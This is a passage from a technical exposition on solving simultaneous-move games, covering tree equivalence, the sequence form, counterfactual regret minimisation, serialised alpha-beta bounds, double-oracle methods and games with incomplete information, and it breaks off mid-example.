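A tree must place one player's move first, but the rules of a simultaneous game do not determine whose. Comparing the matrices of complete plans that the two possible trees produce shows that the order does not affect the equilibria.

Such a matrix often contains duplicate rows or columns. In the two-round hide-and-seek game, a complete plan for the searcher specifies a first move, a move after a miss on the left and a move after a miss on the right, which gives eight plans. But a searcher who starts on the left never uses the instruction for a miss on the right, and vice versa, so only four plans differ in how they play out. Merging all plans that give the same payoffs against every opposing plan produces the reduced normal form.

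F. B. Thompson studied when two trees have the same reduced normal form in *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, a 1952 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. He defined four elementary changes to a tree:

- **Interchange of moves.** If one player moves directly after another without seeing that move, the two can swap places.
- **Coalescing of moves.** If a player makes two decisions and learns nothing in between except his or her own first choice, one larger decision can replace them.
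- **Addition of a superfluous move.** The tree can gain or lose a decision that has no effect on the outcome.
- **Inflation and deflation.** Information sets can split or merge where the only difference lies in what a player knows about his or her own earlier moves.

Thompson proved that two finite games have the same reduced normal form exactly when a series of these changes turns one tree into the other. The fourth change was controversial because it merges information sets in a way that can make players forget their own moves. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argued that it does not preserve the strategic features of a game. They modified one of the other three changes and showed that games with perfect recall then do not need the fourth.

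For simultaneous choices, the interchange of moves is enough to turn the tree in which one player moves first into the tree in which the other does. In rock, paper, scissors, each player has the same three plans whoever writes first, and each pair of plans leads to the same payoff in both trees. In longer games, repeating the swap in every round has the same effect. The two trees therefore have the same reduced normal form, and so the same value and Nash equilibria, apart from differences between duplicate plans. This also holds for games that are not zero-sum.

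*Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) allows several players to act at the same node, so a hidden move can be turned back into a joint one. This is possible when a player is inactive at a node but every continuation from it passes through a single information set of that player. The player's decision can then move up to the earlier node, because nothing the player learns in between could affect it. In the hidden-move tree for rock, paper, scissors, all three branches from the first player's node lead to the second player's only information set. Moving the second player's decision up to the root makes both players active there, which restores the original joint choice. In the serialised game, the three branches lead to three different information sets, so the decision cannot be moved up.

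For finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves, Battigalli and his co-authors prove that this operation, coalescing and their inverses can turn any tree into any other that gives the players the same plans and the same map from plans to endings. They also prove that each tree has a unique smallest form, which neither operation can reduce further. A mechanical procedure can therefore recover the joint choices of a simultaneous game from its hidden-move tree.

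Researchers in other fields also treat the two descriptions as equivalent. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* classifies games between an attacker and a defender by who moves first and what the other side sees. It omits the sequential game in which the defender moves second and sees nothing, because that game is the same as the simultaneous one.

### One format for every game

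This encoding lets a programmer write one solver for both games with hidden information and games with simultaneous moves. Poker hides cards and Goofspiel hides the opponent's current bid, but a tree represents both with information sets. A game can also combine the two, for instance if players with private cards bid simultaneously, and the tree needs no new kind of node.

An early system built on this principle was Gala, which Koller and Pfeffer describe in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*. Its game descriptions use three basic operations, which let a player or chance choose, reveal a fact to a player, and end the game with a result. Gala builds the tree by playing through all the choices, and groups nodes where a player has the same information. Their example is a version of tic-tac-toe in which each player may write either an x or an o and the opponent learns only which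 square was used. The same operations can describe a simultaneous round if the program reveals the choices only after both players have made them.

OpenSpiel, the library by Lanctot and colleagues, stores simultaneous-move games with joint actions but includes a wrapper that converts them into turn-based games with hidden moves. Users have to apply this wrapper to a matrix game before they can run OpenSpiel's fictitious play on it, because the implementation works on trees. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponent's average past strategy. The documentation of Gambit, a software package for game theory, still lists the wrapper among the OpenSpiel games.

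Joint moves can also serve as a common format. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a turn-based game becomes a simultaneous one if "pass" is the only legal action for players when it is not their turn, so they call the simultaneous format slightly more general. According to *PettingZoo* (2020), a paper on software for multi-agent learning, interfaces in which all agents act together are standard in that field but are a poor conceptual fit for strictly turn-based games such as poker. A format with joint moves also needs a way to record private information before it can cover poker.

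The shared format is useful in practice because two methods, the sequence form and counterfactual regret minimisation, solve game trees quickly.

### The sequence form

A behavioural strategy can be described with few numbers, but they are awkward to optimise. If the searcher looks left first with probability p and, after a miss, looks left again with probability q, the expected payoff contains the product pq, which a linear program cannot handle. The matrix of complete plans avoids such products of unknowns, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

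Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel solved this problem in 1994 with the sequence form, which Gala uses. Its unknowns are the probabilities of a player's own sequences of actions, rather than p and q. The weight of a sequence is the product of the player's action probabilities along it, which is the probability that the player makes these moves if the opponent's moves and chance events allow them.

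In the two-round hide-and-seek game, being found on the left costs the hider 1 and being found on the right costs 2, and payments in the second round count half. Let x_L be the probability that the searcher starts on the left, and let x_LR be the weight of looking left first and then right after a miss. The other sequences follow the same pattern. The weights describe a strategy if none is negative and

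- x_L + x_R = 1
- x_LL + x_LR = x_L
- x_RL + x_RR = x_R.

Each equation divides the weight that arrives at an information set among the actions there.

The program also has to allow for the hider's best reply. Let v be the total that the searcher can guarantee, u_L the part that comes from the second round if the hider starts on the left, and u_R the same if the hider starts on the right. A hider who starts on the left reaches the second round only if the searcher starts on the right. The program is then:

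- maximise v
- subject to v ≤ x_L + u_L and v ≤ 2x_R + u_R
- with u_L ≤ ½x_RL and u_L ≤ x_RR
- and u_R ≤ ½x_LL and u_R ≤ x_LR.

The second line covers the hider's two possible first moves, and the last two lines cover the hider's second move after each of them. Every term is linear because a single unknown replaces each product of the searcher's probabilities.

The solution has x_L = 5/7, x_LL = 10/21 and x_RL = 4/21. Its value is 17/21, or about 0.810, the same as backward induction with joint moves gave. Dividing the weight of each sequence by the weight of the sequence before it recovers the behavioural strategy. After a miss on the left, the searcher looks left again with probability (10/21)/(5/7) = ⅔. After a miss on the right, the probability of looking left is (4/21)/(2/7), which is also ⅔, because the program solves the same one-round game after either miss.

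In general, the program has one unknown for each of the player's sequences and one equation for each of the player's information sets. It also has one unknown for each of the opponent's information sets and one inequality for each action available at those sets. The number of unknowns and constraints therefore grows only linearly with the size of the tree. Perfect recall is essential because it ensures that only one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of that player's information sets.

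A player can have far fewer sequences than complete plans. Suppose two players play rock, paper, scissors three times and see both moves after each round. Each player then has 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 information sets and 274 sequences, counting the empty one. Each also has 3⁹¹ complete plans, and 3¹³ = 1,594,323 remain even after merging plans that differ only at information sets ruled out by the player's own earlier moves. Koller and Pfeffer make a similar comparison for a simplified poker game with n cards. One player has 3ⁿ different courses of action and the other has 4ⁿ, but each has only 4n + 1 sequences. With ten cards, each player has 41 sequences, compared with 59,049 courses of action for the first player and 1,048,576 for the second.

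### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The sequence form solves the whole tree with one linear program. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which improves both players' strategies step by step and needs only a simple calculation at each information set.

Regret measures how much more a fixed action would have earned than the strategy a player actually used. CFR computes it separately at every information set, using a quantity called the counterfactual value. For an action a at an information set I, this is

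q(I, a) = Σ π(h) u(h, a),

where the sum runs over the nodes h in I. The factor π(h) is the probability that the opponent's and chance's moves lead to h, and u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff after choosing a there. The player's own earlier moves do not count in π(h), as if the player had tried to reach I. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute q(I, a) for every action at every information set, assuming both players use their current strategies.
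2. Subtract the average of these values under the player's current mix at I. The result is the regret for each action in this iteration.
3. Add it to a running total for that action.
4. In the next iteration, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total if the total is positive, and with probability 0 otherwise. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.

In the two-round hide-and-seek game, both players start by choosing left or right with equal probability at every decision point. If the searcher misses in the first round, the second round is worth ⅜ to them. Looking left first earns ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅜ = 11/16, and looking right first earns ½ × 2 + ½ × ⅜ = 19/16. The average is 15/16, so the regrets are −¼ for left and +¼ for right.

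The same calculation applies at the searcher's other information sets. After a miss on the left, the hider must have started on the right, which has probability ½. Looking left again finds the hider half the time, for a payoff of ½, so its counterfactual value is ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. Looking right has a counterfactual value of ½ × ½ × 1 = ¼. The regrets are −1/16 for looking left and +1/16 for looking right.

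In the second iteration, the searcher therefore always looks right. The hider's regrets have the opposite signs, so the hider always hides on the left. Looking left first would have earned the searcher 1 instead of 0. The searcher's total regrets become ¾ for left and ¼ for right, so in the third iteration the searcher looks left first with probability ¾.

The probability of starting on the left has gone from ½ to 0 to ¾, and it can keep swinging, but each player's average strategy over all iterations converges. At each information set, the average gives more weight to iterations in which the player's own moves were more likely to lead there. In this example, the average probability of starting on the left approaches 5/7.

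Zinkevich and his co-authors proved that reducing counterfactual regret at every information set also reduces overall regret in the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, when both players' average regret is close to zero, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Zinkevich and his co-authors used CFR to solve simplified versions of limit Texas hold'em poker with up to 10¹² states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

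These four steps do not depend on why the nodes in an information set look alike, whether the opponent holds an unknown card or has just made an unknown choice. A solver developed for poker can therefore run unchanged on the hidden-move encoding of Goofspiel.

### What the tree leaves out

This generality also has a cost. In hide and seek, play continues after a round in two cases: the searcher looks left while the hider is on the right, or the reverse. Two histories can therefore lead to the second round, four to the third and 512 to the tenth. If the game lasts ten rounds, each player has

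1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

information sets. Backward induction with joint moves needs ten 2×2 matrices, one for each number of rounds left. With twenty rounds, the numbers are 1,048,575 and twenty. The difference comes from facts about the game that the states express directly and the tree does not.

One such fact is where a round ends. The tree is a sequence of single moves, and cutting it in the middle of a round would split an information set. A solver can find the boundaries by checking, for each node, whether any information set has nodes both inside and outside the subtree that starts there. If none does, a subgame starts at that node. The start of every round passes this test, while the second player's nodes fail it whenever the first player had more than one move available. The solver can then work backwards through the subgames, solving a matrix game at each one. The boundaries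 are therefore easy to recover, but in the ten-round game the solver would still have 1,023 matrices to solve, because the test does not detect that most of them are copies.

To find the copies, the solver also needs to know which histories lead to the same state. All 512 subgames in the last round of hide and seek are identical, but each appears in the tree as a separate object. The solver can discover that they are identical only by generating the subtrees and comparing them. In Goofspiel, it must also adjust the payoffs, because different bids can leave the players with the same hands and the same remaining spades but different scores. The payoff at a leaf includes points already won, so the payoffs at corresponding leaves of the two subtrees differ by a constant. The solver has to subtract this constant before it can detect that the same strategies are optimal in both.

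A finite tree also cannot represent play that has no last round. Shapley's equation v = Tv describes such play with one number per state. OpenSpiel allows some games to contain cycles, as Markov games do, but a game with cycles is not a tree.

Cutting play off after a fixed number of rounds gives an approximation. For hide and seek with γ = ½, four rounds are enough to come close to the value. But with γ = 0.99, each tenfold reduction in the general error bound takes about 230 more rounds. If every continuing history splits into two each round, a tree with 230 rounds has about 10⁶⁹ information sets per player.

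How much these omissions cost an exact solver in practice depends on how often different histories lead to the same state.

### Does it matter who moves first?

Thompson's interchange of moves guarantees that the order within a round does not affect the set of equilibria, but the order can still affect which equilibrium an algorithm finds.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) discuss such a case in *Off-Belief Learning*, which studies cooperative games where all players receive the same payoff and have to coordinate without agreeing on conventions beforehand. Their method trains each player to assume that all past actions came from a fixed policy, such as random play, and that all future actions will come from the policy being trained. This gives a unique result in turn-based games, but may not when moves are simultaneous. If two players each choose one of two actions and score 1 for a match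 and 0 otherwise, the method could settle on either action. Hu and colleagues therefore convert simultaneous choices into hidden moves. The second player then assumes that the first has played the fixed policy, and this assumption selects one of the equilibria. They add that the order of these moves may change the learned policy.

A small example shows how. Alice and Bob each choose A or B, and both receive the payoff in the table.

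| | Bob: A | Bob: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alice: B** | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the fixed policy chooses A and B with equal probability. If Bob moves second, he expects 3 from A and 1.5 from B, so he chooses A. Alice anticipates this and also chooses A, so they receive 4. If Alice moves second, she expects 2 from A and 2.5 from B, so she chooses B. Bob then also chooses B, and they receive 3. Both outcomes are equilibria of the simultaneous game, and the order of the hidden moves determines which one the method selects. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so selecting a different one would not change what an optimal strategy guarantees.

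The order also introduces an asymmetry. In rock, paper, scissors, the matrix treats both players alike, but in the tree one of them moves first. To avoid this, *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* (Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg, 2000) defines a standard tree for each matrix that preserves all the symmetries of the original game.

Game theorists disagree about whether the order of unseen moves matters. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued that transformations like Thompson's are irrelevant to correct decisions. Liu (2019), in *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure*, disagrees, citing experiments in which the order of decisions influenced people's choices. She also shows that moving only part of an information set can leave one information set both before and after another, so methods that eliminate bad strategies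 in order of time no longer work. Swapping the two moves of a round in the encoding of a Markov game does not cause this problem, because every information set lies within a single round.

Battigalli and colleagues give a simpler reason why players may care about the order. Only the first mover can fear, or hope, that someone is spying on their choice. The encoding depends on the second player not seeing that choice, and if they do see it, the two are playing the serialised game.

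## Letting the second player see the first move

Removing the dashed line from the tree for matching pennies changed its value from 0 to −1. Some programs are deliberately designed to allow this kind of error because the serialised game is much easier to solve. The error can only favour the second mover, so solving the game in both orders gives a lower and an upper bound on the true value.

### What perfect information buys

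The serialised game uses the same matrices as Shapley's method but does something simpler with them. If the row player moves first, the value of state s satisfies

v(s) = max over a of (min over b of [r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′)]).

If the column player moves first, the max and the min swap places. Changing every entry of a matrix by at most d changes this max-min by at most d, so Shapley's contraction argument still applies and the equation has exactly one solution. The first mover needs only one action per state, and the second mover needs one reply to each action. Randomising can't help the first mover, because the opponent sees the chosen action before replying.

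This explains why games with perfect information have rational values if their data are rational. Once both players have fixed one action in every position, the game is a Markov chain whose values solve a system of linear equations. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) uses this fact in its solver. Solving such a system takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

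In the hide-and-seek game, if the searcher moves first, the hider picks the other side every time and is never found, so the value is 0. If the hider moves first, the searcher always finds them, so the hider chooses the left, where they lose 1 instead of 2, and the value is 1. Both values are rational, unlike the simultaneous game's value of 2 − √(4/3) ≈ 0.845.

Perfect information also allows alpha-beta pruning, the technique behind classical chess programs. Suppose the row player moves first in this matrix:

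| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 4 | 1 |
| **bottom** | 0 | 3 |

A search that examines the top row first finds that this row guarantees the row player 1. The first entry in the bottom row is 0, so the column player could hold the row player to 0 there. The row player will choose the top row whatever the last entry is, so the search can skip that entry. In a real game, the skipped entry could stand for a subtree with millions of positions. If the search examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of positions it must examine to roughly the square root of the total, which lets it search twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

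This shortcut fails when the players move simultaneously. The value of the matrix is then 2, and the row player should choose each row half the time. If the skipped entry were 100 instead of 3, the value would be about 3.88. One bad entry does not rule out a row, because a row that is poor on its own can still be valuable in a mix.

### Turn-based and simultaneous games compared

*On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) treats turn-based games as special cases of Shapley's games, which allow simultaneous moves, so solving Shapley's games can't be easier than solving turn-based ones. How much harder it is depends on the discount factor and on whether an approximate answer is enough.

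For a fixed discount factor, strategy iteration solves turn-based games quickly and exactly. It is Hoffman and Karp's method applied to games with one mover per state. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (2010) that the number of arithmetic operations it needs is polynomial in the number of states and actions, however large or precise the rewards and probabilities are.

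The method stops because there are only finitely many deterministic strategies and each iteration improves on the last. In the hide-and-seek game with the hider moving first, a hider who starts by always choosing the right loses 2, then switches to the left, loses 1 and cannot improve further. With simultaneous moves, Hoffman and Karp's estimates approach the value but never reach it, because each estimate is rational and the value is irrational.

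The bound for strategy iteration grows with 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. The standard hard case is the simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon analysed in 1992. Each position belongs to one player or to chance, and the row player tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target. A deterministic strategy for the row player can prove that the game's value is at least ½, and one for the column player can prove that it is below ½. Checking either proof means solving the Markov decision process that the strategy leaves for the other player. Deciding whether the value is at least ½ is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems with short proofs for both answers. Many problems in this class turned out to have polynomial-time algorithms.

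Several results from late 2026 come close to such an algorithm for turn-based games:

- In October, OpenAI released a quasipolynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic games in which the payoff is the long-run average reward.
- The fixed-point algorithm of Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, also from October, solves simple stochastic games exactly in quasipolynomial time.
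- In November, Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm that is strongly polynomial if the number k of chance positions is fixed. It builds partly on OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, released the same month.

With k = 0, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues solves deterministic average-reward games in polynomial time, settling a problem that had been open for decades. But for a game of size N, the algorithm's running time is N to a power that grows like 2ᵏ, so it is not polynomial for games with many chance positions. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that finding a polynomial-time algorithm for all simple stochastic games was still an open problem in November 2026.

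Asadi and Chatterjee study the same kind of game with simultaneous moves. Earlier researchers had shown that deciding whether its value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide whether the square roots of some whole numbers add up to at most a given number. A calculator is enough for most cases, but the sum can match the given number to very many decimal places, and nobody knows whether the right answer always has a short proof.

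Asadi and Chatterjee prove that the threshold question is also at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether the result of a given series of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. Repeated squaring can make the number of digits grow exponentially with the number of steps, so writing out the result to check its sign is not feasible.

A strategy is also easier to write down as a proof in the turn-based version, because it needs no probabilities. With simultaneous moves, even a nearly optimal strategy can require probabilities so small that their ordinary representation takes exponential space.

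Simultaneous-move and turn-based games are much closer in complexity when an approximation is enough. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that distinguishing values clearly above a threshold from values clearly below it is in NP ∩ coNP for simultaneous moves too. With discounting, Soleymani and Farina's algorithm approximates the values of both kinds of game.

A solver can round the approximation to an exact answer only in the turn-based case. The value is then a fraction, and the game's description limits its denominator. Two different fractions with denominators of at most D are at least 1/D² apart, so a close enough approximation leaves only one candidate. This argument does not work if the value may be irrational.

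### Why the second mover gains

Becker and Sunberg's objection that turn-based models favour the second mover is easy to make precise for a single matrix with value V. Let p be the value if the row player moves first and o the value if the column player does. Then

p = max over i of (min over j of aᵢⱼ) ≤ V ≤ min over j of (max over i of aᵢⱼ) = o.

The row that guarantees p against an opponent who sees it also guarantees p against one who does not. V is the most that any mix of rows can guarantee, and a single row counts as a mix, so V is at least p. By the same argument for the column player, V is at most o. In the matrix from the pruning example, p = 1, V = 2 and o = 3.

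In 2013, Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues extended this result to whole trees by induction in *Using Double-Oracle Method and Serialized Alpha-Beta Search for Pruning*. Let p(s), v(s) and o(s) be the three values of the game from position s. They are equal at the end of the game. Suppose that p is at most v at every position that can follow s.

1. The matrix at s built from the values p then has no entry larger than the matrix built from the values v.
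2. Lowering entries cannot raise the value of a matrix game, so the value of the p matrix is at most v(s).
3. By the result for a single matrix, p(s), the largest row minimum of the p matrix, is at most that matrix's value.

These steps give p(s) ≤ v(s), and a symmetric argument gives v(s) ≤ o(s). The bounds also hold for discounted games without a last round, because they hold for every number of rounds n and the values converge as n grows. In the hide-and-seek game, the inequalities are 0 ≤ 0.845 ≤ 1.

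The lower bound is exact if and only if the row player has an optimal strategy that does not randomise. Seeing a move that they could have predicted gives the opponent no advantage. The upper bound is exact under the same condition on the column player. If the two bounds are equal, they give the true value, and no linear program is needed. For example, Bošanský and colleagues use a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (3, 4), which is worth 3 whichever player moves first.

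The first mover's strategy is safe in the simultaneous game because it is designed for an opponent who sees every choice. For the hider, that strategy is to always hide on the left, so the hider never loses more than 1. The second mover's strategy has no such guarantee because it consists of replies to moves that the player will not see in the simultaneous game. In the serialised game, the searcher's reply to a hider on the left is to look left. A searcher who always looks left in the simultaneous game gets nothing if the hider switches to the right.

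### Exact solutions from two wrong games

Bošanský and colleagues use these bounds to speed up backward induction without giving up the exact answer. Their first algorithm, BIαβ, works as follows:

1. Run alpha-beta search on the whole game in both orders. If the two values are equal, stop.
2. Otherwise, start building the matrix for the current position. For each pair of actions, run both searches on the position that follows.
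3. If the two values for that position are equal, use them in the matrix. If not, solve that position by repeating steps 2 to 4 there.
4. Solve the completed matrix by linear programming.

If neither player has to randomise anywhere, two searches solve the whole game. In the worst case, every position requires a mixed strategy. The algorithm then solves as many linear programs as plain backward induction and also wastes time on searches that don't help.

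Their other algorithm, DOαβ, also avoids filling in the whole matrix. It uses the double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. The method starts with one action per player and solves the matrix restricted to those actions. It then finds each player's best reply among all their actions, adds these replies to the restricted matrix and solves it again. When neither player has a better reply outside the restricted matrix, its solution also solves the full one.

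For example, start with the top left entry of this matrix:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| **centre** | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **bottom** | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The column player's best reply to the top row is the middle column, which concedes 0. The row player's best reply to the middle column is the centre row, which earns 4. The restricted matrix now has rows (3, 0) and (1, 4). Its value is 2, with an even mix of rows and the left column chosen two thirds of the time. The bottom row earns only ⅔ against that mix of columns, and the right column concedes 5.5 against the mix of rows, so neither player gains by adding a row or column. The value of the full matrix is therefore also 2, which the algorithm found without needing the 7 in the corner.

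In a game tree, each matrix entry stands for a subgame, and DOαβ uses the serialised bounds to avoid solving many of them. Suppose the column player plays two columns with equal probability and the row player's best reply so far earns 0.6. Another row leads to two unsolved subgames, worth at most 0.3 and 0.8. That row can earn at most ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.55, so the algorithm discards it without solving either subgame.

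Bošanský and colleagues tested these algorithms on Goofspiel with seven cards per suit, where both players knew the order of the prize cards in advance. In one version only winning, tying or losing counted, and in the other the payoff was the number of points. The table shows averages over ten card orders. The position counts exclude positions that only the alpha-beta searches visited.

| Algorithm | Win, tie or lose | Points |
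|---|---|---|
| Plain backward induction | 32 million positions, over 2.5 hours | about the same |
| Double oracle without bounds | over 6 million, almost 30 minutes | slightly slower |
| BIαβ | 198,986, under 4 minutes | over 2 million, 32 minutes |
| DOαβ | 79,105, under 3 minutes | over 300,000, under 13 minutes |

The bounds help less when points count because they are equal less often. In the win-tie-lose version, a position where one player can force a win has the same value whichever player bids first, but when points count, seeing the opponent's bid can still gain a little more there.

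The results in a pursuit game were similar. One player controlled two pursuers and the other controlled an evader on a 5×5 grid for six moves. Plain backward induction took more than 13 hours, BIαβ almost 10 minutes and DOαβ less than 3. The double-oracle method without bounds took about 9 minutes, so neither the bounds nor the double-oracle method accounts for the whole improvement.

Oshi-Zumo, a game in which two players bid coins to push a wrestler off the board, came close to the best case. With 13 coins each, plain backward induction took almost two hours, but one alpha-beta search for each order of moves solved the game. With 15 or more coins each, the bounds at the start of the game were no longer equal because the players had to randomise.

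In their 2013 experiments, Bošanský and colleagues also found games on which DOαβ was slower than plain backward induction. When they drew every final payoff independently between 0 and 1, DOαβ fully evaluated less than half of the positions but took over 140% of the time backward induction took. When the random payoffs were either 0 or 1, it took less than 83%. Pruning relies on good moves leading mostly to good positions, which doesn't happen in games with independent random payoffs.

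### How often players need to randomise

For five games, Bošanský and colleagues report how many positions at each depth had a mixed strategy in the equilibrium that backward induction found. Adding up the depths gives these totals:

| Game | Positions | With a mixed strategy | Rounds with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oshi-Zumo, 10 coins | 258,060 | 30 (0.01%) | early |
| Tron, 5×6 grid | 354,218 | 462 (0.13%) | mostly middle |
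| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 18,426 | 321 (1.7%) | all but the last |
| Pursuit, 4×4 grid, 5 moves | 257,713 | 7,797 (3.0%) | later |
| Random game, 4 actions, 5 moves | 69,905 | 49,116 (70%) | all |

In Tron, each player leaves a wall behind them and loses by running into one. The players may have to randomise when they meet in the middle of the board. Once they have divided the board between them, each only has to fill their own area efficiently, which requires no randomness.

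These percentages can understate how much mixing matters in play. In Goofspiel, 14,400 of the 18,426 positions are in the last round, when each player has only one card left. Among the other positions, 8% have a mixed strategy. The opening position has one, so every game begins with a randomised bid, and a program that bids deterministically can be exploitable from the first round.

The location of the mixed positions also affects how much the bounds help. In Oshi-Zumo, the mixed positions are near the start, and alpha-beta search can solve the large endgames below them exactly. In the pursuit game, they are near the end, when the pursuers close in. If the two move orders give different values there, the difference can carry over to all the positions that lead to them.

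### Combat in real time

Some programs play directly from a serialised search because they have too little time to compute an exact solution. Churchill, Saffidine and Buro (2012), in *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios*, did this for small battles in the real-time strategy game StarCraft. A competition for StarCraft programs allowed 50 milliseconds of computing per frame, and they gave their search 5 milliseconds of that. Solving such battles exactly is unrealistic. Even if the units cannot move, deciding which side survives is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

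Units in StarCraft need time to reload after firing, so in most frames neither side has a decision to make. The search skips ahead to the next moment when some unit can act. If both sides can act then, one chooses first and the other replies. The search carries out the first side's move only after listing the second side's options, so a unit that is about to die can still fire, but the second side keeps the advantage of seeing the first side's choice.

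To avoid always favouring the same side, Churchill and colleagues tried alternating the order and choosing it at random. They show that the resulting value still lies between the two serialised bounds, but it need not be close to the true value. In the hide-and-seek game, the true value is 0.845. Alternating gives ½ if the searcher moves first in the opening round and 1 if the hider does, while tossing a coin before each round gives ⅔.

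The search beat commonly used combat scripts in battles with up to eight units on each side. These scripts follow simple rules, such as attacking the closest enemy, and Churchill and colleagues describe them as highly exploitable. The result therefore supports serialised search as a practical improvement on scripts, but it does not show how much an opponent who anticipated the search could gain against it.

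### When the advantage disappears

The second mover benefits from reacting to a complete move. In pursuit and other games where players steer continuously, a model can use shorter moves, which may give the second mover less to react to. Differential games have no separate moves. Their state x changes at a rate f(x, u, v), where the minimising player controls u and the maximising player controls v.

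Over a short time τ, the choice of u and v affects the outcome by about τ times

ξ · f(x, u, v) + l(x, u, v).

Here l is the rate at which payoff accumulates, and ξ measures how strongly the value of the game responds to a change in each coordinate of the state. Isaacs' condition, named after Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered the theory of these games, requires that for every x and ξ

min over u of (max over v of [ξ · f + l]) = max over v of (min over u of [ξ · f + l]).

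The choice at each instant then has a saddle point, like a matrix game in which neither player needs to randomise, and seeing the other player's control first brings no advantage. The condition holds whenever f and l are each the sum of a term that depends on u and a term that depends on v. For example, if two players each steer their own vehicle, each player's best control at each instant does not depend on the control the other chooses at that instant.

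The condition can fail when the controls interact. Suppose x starts at 0 and changes at the rate uv, where the minimising player chooses u and the maximising player chooses v, each either −1 or 1, and the payoff is x at time T. If the maximising player sees u first, they can match it and finish with T. If the minimising player sees v first, they can choose the opposite and hold the payoff to −T. Shortening the steps does not reduce the gap between T and −T, because the second mover has the advantage at every step.

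In *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use Isaacs' condition to justify a turn-based approximation. In each step of length τ, one player announces an action and the other replies. They prove that, for small enough τ, the announcing player can use the resulting strategy in the continuous game with as little loss as desired. The discrepancy in each step is at most of order τ². A game of length T has T/τ steps, so the total discrepancy is at most of order τ and vanishes as the steps get shorter.

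They apply this to a model of American football with 22 players, in which only the offence knows which of two plays it is running. The offence may still randomise, but it does so to hide its intention, and it never needs to mix more than two actions at a time.

This result weakens Becker and Sunberg's objection for some continuous pursuit games, but the proof assumes that payoffs change gradually with the state. A game won or lost by capture does not meet this assumption, because a tiny difference in position can decide the outcome.

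## Keeping joint moves and recording what each player observes

In the games so far, the players have known everything except the opponent's current choice. Many games with simultaneous moves also hide other information, such as a bidder's budget or a team's plan. Solving one matrix per state no longer works for these games. The hidden-move encoding still works, but its information sets describe what a player knows only at that player's turns. Some researchers see this omission as the real weakness of the extensive form. They prefer a model that keeps joint moves and records what each player observes.

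### Why one matrix per state fails

Suppose chance picks one of two states with equal probability, and the players then repeatedly play that state's matrix game. Both see all the actions, but only the row player learns the state.

| | State 1: left | State 1: right | State 2: left | State 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) adapts this example from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who studied such games in the 1960s. The column player must not see the payments either, because a payment of 1 after top and left would reveal that the state is 1. In the general version of the model in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025), only the informed player knows each round's payoff.

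Each matrix on its own has value 0, because a column player who knew the state would choose right in state 1 and left in state 2. The row player's natural choices are top in state 1 and bottom in state 2, which are never worse than the alternatives. These choices earn ½ on average in the first round, but the column player can then infer the state from them, so every later round is worth 0.

The row player does better by ignoring the state and tossing a fair coin every round. The column player then learns nothing about the state, and the row player earns ¼ per round. If payoffs are scaled so that earning 1 every round gives a total of 1, the coin gives ¼ and the natural choices give (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 when γ = 0.99.

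Sometimes the row player does better by revealing the state. If each 1 in the table becomes −1, both matrices still have value 0. But the row player can now play bottom in state 1 and top in state 2 and lose nothing, even when the column player knows the state. If the row player hid the state, it would lose ¼ per round. The separate matrices have the same values in both games, so the row player cannot use those values to decide whether to hide the state.

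Sometimes the best course is to reveal part of the information. In this game, the probability of state 1 is ⅔:

| | State 1: left | State 1: right | State 2: left | State 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **bottom** | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

State 1 on its own is worth ⅔ to the row player, and state 2 is worth −⅔. Over a long game, revealing the state earns the row player ⅔ × ⅔ − ⅓ × ⅔ = 2/9 per round on average, and hiding it earns 0. The row player can do better by using the first move as an imperfect signal. In state 2 they play bottom, and in state 1 they play top with probability ¾ and bottom with probability ¼.

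- After top, which has probability ½, the column player knows that it is state 1. The row player uses the optimal mix for that matrix and earns ⅔ per round.
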